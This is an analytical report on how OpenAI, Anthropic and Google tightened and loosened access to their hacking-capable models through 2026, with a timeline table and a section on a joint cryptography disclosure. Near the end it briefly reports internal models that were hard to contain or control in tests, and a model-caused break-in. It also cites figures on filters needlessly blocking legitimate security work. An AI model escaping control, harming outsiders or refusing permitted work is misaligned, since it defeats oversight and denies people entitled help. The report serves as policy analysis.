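Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. In October, Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The Amazon report would almost certainly not have met that standard. Such a high standard protects a company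 from a sudden ban based on weak evidence, but leaves most release decisions to competing developers.

None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, so American developers might still face different rules in different states. Congress also can't stop a Beijing company such as Moonshot from publishing a model's weights. Each new Moonshot release would give American companies a reason to ask the regulator for looser limits.

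## Who moved first and who followed in 2026

OpenAI moved first in 2026, releasing GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5. It was the first model the company had rated High for hacking. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack, but was adding its strongest cyber safeguards yet as a precaution. Two months later, Anthropic went further and withheld Mythos Preview from the public. By November 9, those two companies and Google had together made at least 17 changes to who could use their most cyber-capable models or what they could use them for.

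In the table, "looser" means that more people could use the model or that it blocked less of their work. The fifth column shows the number of days since the most recent entry by either rival.

| Date | Move | Compared with the developer's earlier model | Compared with the nearest rival | Days since a rival's move | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex, with a verified-access pilot | Tighter | No similar scheme yet | None yet | First High rating |
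| Apr 7 | Anthropic: Mythos Preview, partners only | Tighter | Tighter | 61 | Hacking skill; safeguards not ready |
| Apr 14 | OpenAI: GPT-5.4-Cyber, vetted defenders | Looser | Looser | 7 | Preparing defenders for stronger models |
| Late April | OpenAI: GPT-5.5, everyone, filtered | Similar | Looser | 23 at most | Existing kinds of safeguard expected to be enough |
| Jun 9 | Anthropic: Fable 5, everyone, filtered | Looser | Probably tighter | 40 or more | Stronger safeguards |
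| Jun 22 | OpenAI: stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber, verified defenders | Similar, with more partners | Looser, as Anthropic's models were offline | 13 | Helping more defenders |
| Jun 26 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, about 20 customers at first | Tighter | Similar | 17 | Government request |
| Aug 10 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6-Cyber, approved customers | Looser | Looser | 62 | Defenders' time running short |
| Aug 21 | Anthropic: Mythos 5 inside a scanning product | Looser | Tighter | 11 | Less risk if customers see only the results |
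| Sep 1 | Anthropic: Fable 5.1, everyone, filtered | Looser | Unclear | 22 | Customer feedback |
| Sep 2 | Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, vetted organisations | New programme | Similar | 1 | Model has looser safeguards |
| Sep 3 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, filtered | Tighter | Similar | 1 | First Critical rating |
| Sep 30 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon, vetted defenders first | Tighter for most customers | Similar | 27 | Safety measure |
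| Oct 6 | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1, three verified tiers | Looser | Similar | 6 | Defenders need the best tools |
| Oct 28 | Google: Gemini 4 Carbon, vetted defenders first | Similar | Similar | 22 | Defenders first |
| Nov 5 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber, a few approved customers | Tighter at first | Similar | 8 | Possible misuse |
| Nov 9 | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Looser filters on Fable | Similar | 4 | Fewer needless blocks |

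### Whether close dates mean anything

The timing of these moves is, on its own, very weak evidence that the companies were responding to each other, even though some moves followed a rival's closely enough to look like replies. Of the 15 that followed Mythos Preview, eight or nine came within two weeks of a rival's latest move, depending on the exact day GPT-5.5 went on sale. But the three companies together made a change every two weeks on average. If each had picked its dates at random between April 7 and November 9, about 45% of the moves, or about seven of the 15, would have fallen within two weeks of a rival's.

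Developers mostly tightened access when they had a model with a new level of skill, as OpenAI did with its first High and first Critical ratings and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They then loosened it over the following months. All of Anthropic's changes after April made access easier, except for the stricter filters on Fable 5 when it returned in July. A developer without rivals could follow the same pattern, loosening access as it got better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Competition may still affect how quickly developers loosen access.

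### OpenAI's releases after Mythos Preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin drew a contrast with Anthropic's release, telling reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

OpenAI had probably been working on the model for longer than a week. It had to train a special version of GPT-5.4, it had been verifying users since February, and some of its security partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate work. It also had more than a week's warning about Mythos, whose existence leaked on March 26. Rivalry may well have affected the date and wording of the announcement, but it is less likely to have produced the plan.

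GPT-5.4-Cyber was also weaker than Mythos, which made it easier for OpenAI to give more people access. In AISI's simulated attacks, the ordinary GPT-5.4 did worse than Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could already buy.

GPT-5.5 is a better test because it did almost as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's attack simulation. By April 30, OpenAI was selling it to the general public, with filters, while Anthropic still limited Mythos to its partners. In the two-developer game, a developer releases a model broadly soon after a rival restricts its own only when it loses little from the harm, so this looks like evidence for a race to the bottom.

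But OpenAI had already sold GPT-5.3-Codex the same way in February, before the public knew that Mythos existed. On April 14 OpenAI wrote that it expected versions of its current safeguards to be enough for "upcoming more powerful models", and that only models trained to be more permissive needed tighter controls. Anthropic's example didn't persuade OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.5, but there is no sign that it led OpenAI to loosen its access rules either.

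Anthropic may not have been entirely free to respond to GPT-5.5. In early May, Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state governments and allied countries sign up for its own permissive models. White House pressure on Anthropic could explain part of the difference between the two companies that spring.

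### June to August

Anthropic had published a plan for a general release well before it sold Fable 5, and GPT-5.5 can't have given it the idea. When it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it eventually wanted customers to use models of that class "at scale", and that it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. On May 28 it told customers to expect a Mythos-class model within weeks.

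Competition could have affected the schedule. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set its filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Anthropic could have spent another two months reducing false alarms if it had not been in a hurry. It didn't explain the hurry, but the reason may have been rivals, customers who had been waiting since April, or the stronger models it expected to release in the coming months.

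OpenAI released its stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber 13 days after Fable 5, and ten days after the government ban that took both of Anthropic's new models offline. It gave the model to the same kinds of verified defenders as before, so it did not respond to Fable 5's general release by loosening access. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had been looking to let more businesses use the technology, but the ban interrupted that effort. Four days after the GPT-5.5-Cyber update, officials were limiting OpenAI's next model too, so these weeks don't show what either company would have done without government intervention.

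On Friday, August 7, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, but the following Monday it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0% of its advanced test requests, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* argues that the two decisions are consistent because OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model is, not who gets to use it. That is mostly right, since OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below Critical and couldn't rule out that rating for Astra. But the framework also requires safeguards against misuse before a release, including customer checks.

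Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its scanning product 11 days later. It explained that the partner list had given defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Anthropic therefore did consider a rival's progress, but as a deadline for defenders. The tasks it allowed fit that reasoning. Customers could now use Mythos to find and fix flaws, which other models could increasingly do, but still not to write exploits, which was the weakest skill of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If Anthropic had cared only about lost sales, it would probably have allowed exploit-writing too, since professional testers had been asking for it. But Anthropic also charges for the scans, so its commercial and defensive motives are hard to separate completely.

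### The first three days of September

On September 1, Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, with filters that interrupted security work less often. A little later, OpenAI took the opposite approach, announcing that Astra was coming soon with its most advanced hacking functions limited to a small group of testers. 第一财经's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), a Chinese business news report, gives this order of events. It also reports that Sam Altman said Astra had finished training some time earlier and that OpenAI had slowed down later models where necessary to leave time for safety work.

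OpenAI may have chosen the day to keep Anthropic from getting all the news coverage, since Astra itself wasn't released until September 3. But OpenAI had been building the restrictions since early August, so they weren't a response to Anthropic.

Customers had more to do with Anthropic's change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the new version as a step towards answering their feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them. This is the closest thing in 2026 to direct evidence that a developer loosened an access rule because customers could leave. But it is one founder's account of his own users, and it covers Claude's biology filters as well as its cyber filters.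 Anthropic had also promised to reduce false alarms when it launched Fable 5 in June, before it could know how many customers would leave.

OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get access "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

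The two releases were similar, but Astra's gave defenders a much shorter head start. Glasswing members had a Mythos-class model for 63 days before the public could buy one. Astra's first users had a few days, which is hardly enough to check a large program, let alone fix it. OpenAI can fairly answer that it had spent four weeks on safeguards first, and that the version it sold to everyone blocks almost all requests to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Defenders with special access will keep an advantage for much longer than a few days if nobody finds a reliable way around those filters.

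Google opened its Fairwind Program on September 2 with more than 650 participants. It can't have recruited and checked that many organisations in a day, so the September 1 announcements didn't prompt the programme. The earlier programmes may have prompted it. Google had been a Glasswing partner since April and had seen from the inside how a restricted release worked.

### October and November

Anthropic opened Mythos to verified applicants on October 6, six days after Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders. This was probably not a reply to Google, because Anthropic had announced the change on August 21, 40 days before Argon. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn had already told Axios that the company was working on a more standardised way for vetted users to get Mythos 5, with no clear timeline.

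Anthropic opened the new tiers 119 days after that launch. OpenAI had been verifying users since February, so Anthropic would presumably have moved faster if it had been determined to match OpenAI. The June ban and consultations with officials may have slowed Anthropic down.

Anthropic loosened access only for people it had checked. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the filters on the company's generally available models as conservative and confirms that they still block most cyber work.

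Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a stronger model between October 28 and November 9. Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, and *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had priced the updated models 20% below GPT-6 Astra during an industry price war. If competition for sales were going to undo the restrictions, this would have been a likely time for it, but none of the three sold a permissive model to the general public. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders first, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a handful of approved customers, and Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2 for its verified tiers.

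Anthropic loosened Fable's filters again, and a race to the bottom between filtered models would consist of small steps like this one. Fable 5.1 cut cyber interruptions by about 60% for users of Anthropic's coding tool, and Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. If the two figures are comparable and the second is measured from Fable 5.1, users now see about 18% of the interruptions they saw before September (0.40 × 0.45). Neither figure measures whether more attacks are getting through.

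### How the three came to use similar tiers

By November, all three companies were selling a filtered model to everyone and giving customers who passed checks more freedom. They also released some of their newest models to a small group first. By June 9, Axios had noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were converging on selective access.

In February, OpenAI was verifying users and already had an invitation-only programme for its most permissive models. The dates therefore don't support The Next Web's claim that the US government "set the template" for OpenAI's Daybreak by letting a vetted group of defenders regain access to Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic mentioned an "upcoming Cyber Verification Program" in a footnote to its Glasswing announcement, a week before OpenAI expanded its own scheme.

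OpenAI was the first to check users' identities and the first to give access to hand-picked users. Anthropic was the first to withhold an entire general-purpose model, including capabilities unrelated to security. OpenAI has done that only briefly, with GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request and with Astra for a few days.

The companies may have copied each other, or they may have arrived at similar access rules because they all had to tell professional testers from attackers. Large customers probably also helped make the rules similar. CrowdStrike, for example, has had access through all three companies and could compare what each offered.

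Some of the cooperation is public. In September OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, much as Anthropic had proposed after the June ban.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted access, which is some evidence for a race to the top, since OpenAI and Google could have tried to win Anthropic's frustrated customers by offering fewer restrictions. The evidence would be better if outsiders knew how many applicants each company turned away, because a developer can copy a rival's tiers and then approve nearly everyone.

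### Developers outside the leading three

The main Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, didn't adopt these tiers for their open models. About seven months after Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous to sell, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos at attacking company networks. Anyone could remove whatever safeguards it had.

The American companies were cautious with their newest models, even though Moonshot's releases in theory gave other developers less reason for caution. After Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI put stricter filters on Astra and Google began releasing its general models to defenders first. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in the same month that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

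The most likely explanation is that the best closed models were still well ahead. Astra, for instance, could beat AISI's Zero Energy network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro couldn't. OpenAI can't deflect much blame by pointing to an open model that can't do what Astra does. If so, competition from Moonshot mainly affects access to older abilities, such as finding ordinary flaws, which Anthropic has been unblocking.

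Meta is harder to place because Muse Spark 1.3 may not be good at hacking. Willison quoted the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ranked the newly released model above Astra on its general index in early September. But a model can beat Astra in general ability and still be far behind it at writing exploits. Astra scored 61 on the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges. If Muse Spark was that far behind, Meta never faced the decision that OpenAI did, and its release isn't evidence for or against any theory.

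In this history, Microsoft is mostly a customer and distributor of Mythos. In May, Microsoft and xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed to let the US government test their models before release. This is a weaker commitment than the three leaders' access tiers, because a developer can complete the tests and then sell the model to anyone. The agreements give little indication of how either company would release a model as skilled as Astra.

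These gaps limit what the comparison can prove. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to similar customers and deal with the same officials, and their models are close in strength. A fourth American company with an equally skilled model and weak filters could attract the customers who complain about blocked work. The events in the table don't show how the other three would respond.

### Causes other than rivalry

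No developer cites a rival's launch as the reason for its release date or rules in any of the 17 announcements, unsurprisingly, since few companies would admit to relaxing a safeguard because a competitor had. The developers that mention rivals do so in general terms. OpenAI wrote in February that there would soon be many cyber-capable models "from different providers, including open-weight models", and gave this as a reason to help defenders early.

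Anthropic waited for stronger safeguards before it sold a Mythos-class model, even though rivals were catching up. This is the clearest case of a company delaying a release in that position, and Amodei thinks Anthropic lost much of its lead as a result. He has an interest in saying so, but the dates confirm the delay.

Rising capability explains the August pause better than rivalry does. OpenAI announced on August 7 that, after several days of tests, it had concluded the previous night that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. The pause came within a day of that finding, and neither Anthropic nor Google had made a comparable move in the weeks before.

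Government action explains GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release just as clearly, because OpenAI said at the time that it would have preferred a broader one. From the table alone, OpenAI would appear to have become more cautious after watching Anthropic's models go offline.

The effect of better safeguards is harder to separate from that of commercial pressure. A developer might reduce false alarms because customers want fewer of them, or because it has found a way to do so without helping attackers, and its announcement could be the same in either case. Testing each version of the filters with the same attacks would help distinguish the two. If a new version blocked harmless work less often but stopped just as many attacks, competition would not have weakened the filters.

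A shortage of computing capacity can make a company look cautious. Anthropic waited until it had enough capacity to make Fable 5 a standard part of its more expensive subscriptions in July. Someone who looked only at the dates might have thought the company had relaxed its safety rules.

### Whether to release the strongest models at all

Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading companies, no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal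 use only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later Amodei announced Anthropic's pause.

Restricting a model to internal use would keep it from criminals, but also from every outside defender, including those on the partner lists. The developer would still benefit, because its engineers could use the model to write code and help build the next one. Two companies could therefore stop competing over access and compete even harder in research. The model itself could also still harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

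The employees were reacting to their own companies' test results, so we can't learn much about rivalry from the debate. It resembles the high-cost version of the two-developer game, in which each developer restricts its model whatever the other does. We would learn more if OpenAI started selling a model that can hack while Anthropic was still holding one back.

### The joint statement on cryptography

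On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps data secret and lets computers prove their identity on the internet. In a statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

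OpenAI and Anthropic said the cryptographic weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took this as a strong sign that disaster wasn't imminent, but noted that the companies still wanted everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect the American standards for them.

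Defenders already have the fix, and nearly all the remaining work is installing it. Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses and have plenty of engineers, yet they expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. They had planned to take several years. A hospital or a small bank may well need longer. Publishing the methods now would help attackers throughout that time and do little for defenders, who can switch without knowing how the attack works.

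Both companies had spent the year advertising the flaws their models could find, and a break in widely used cryptography would have been better publicity than any test score. They also kept the dates secret, which gave up the chance to claim they were first. Holding back was fairly easy, however, because neither company was likely to lose customers by withholding a mathematical method, and publishing it could have done enormous harm. The US government also advised on what to disclose and when, so it is hard to judge how willing the companies were to hold back on their own.

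The statement affects access to models as well as to the findings. Both companies are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Because the two rivals announced the same restriction on the same day, neither could portray it as the other's excess of caution. The safeguards will probably block some cryptographers' work, because cryptographers normally establish that a cipher is safe by repeatedly trying to break it.

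The companies themselves endorse that tradition. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they note that not all labs are American. Two companies found weaknesses independently within what they call "recent months", so a third could do the same. Secrecy gives everyone else time to change their systems, but only until another developer trains a model that can make the same discoveries.
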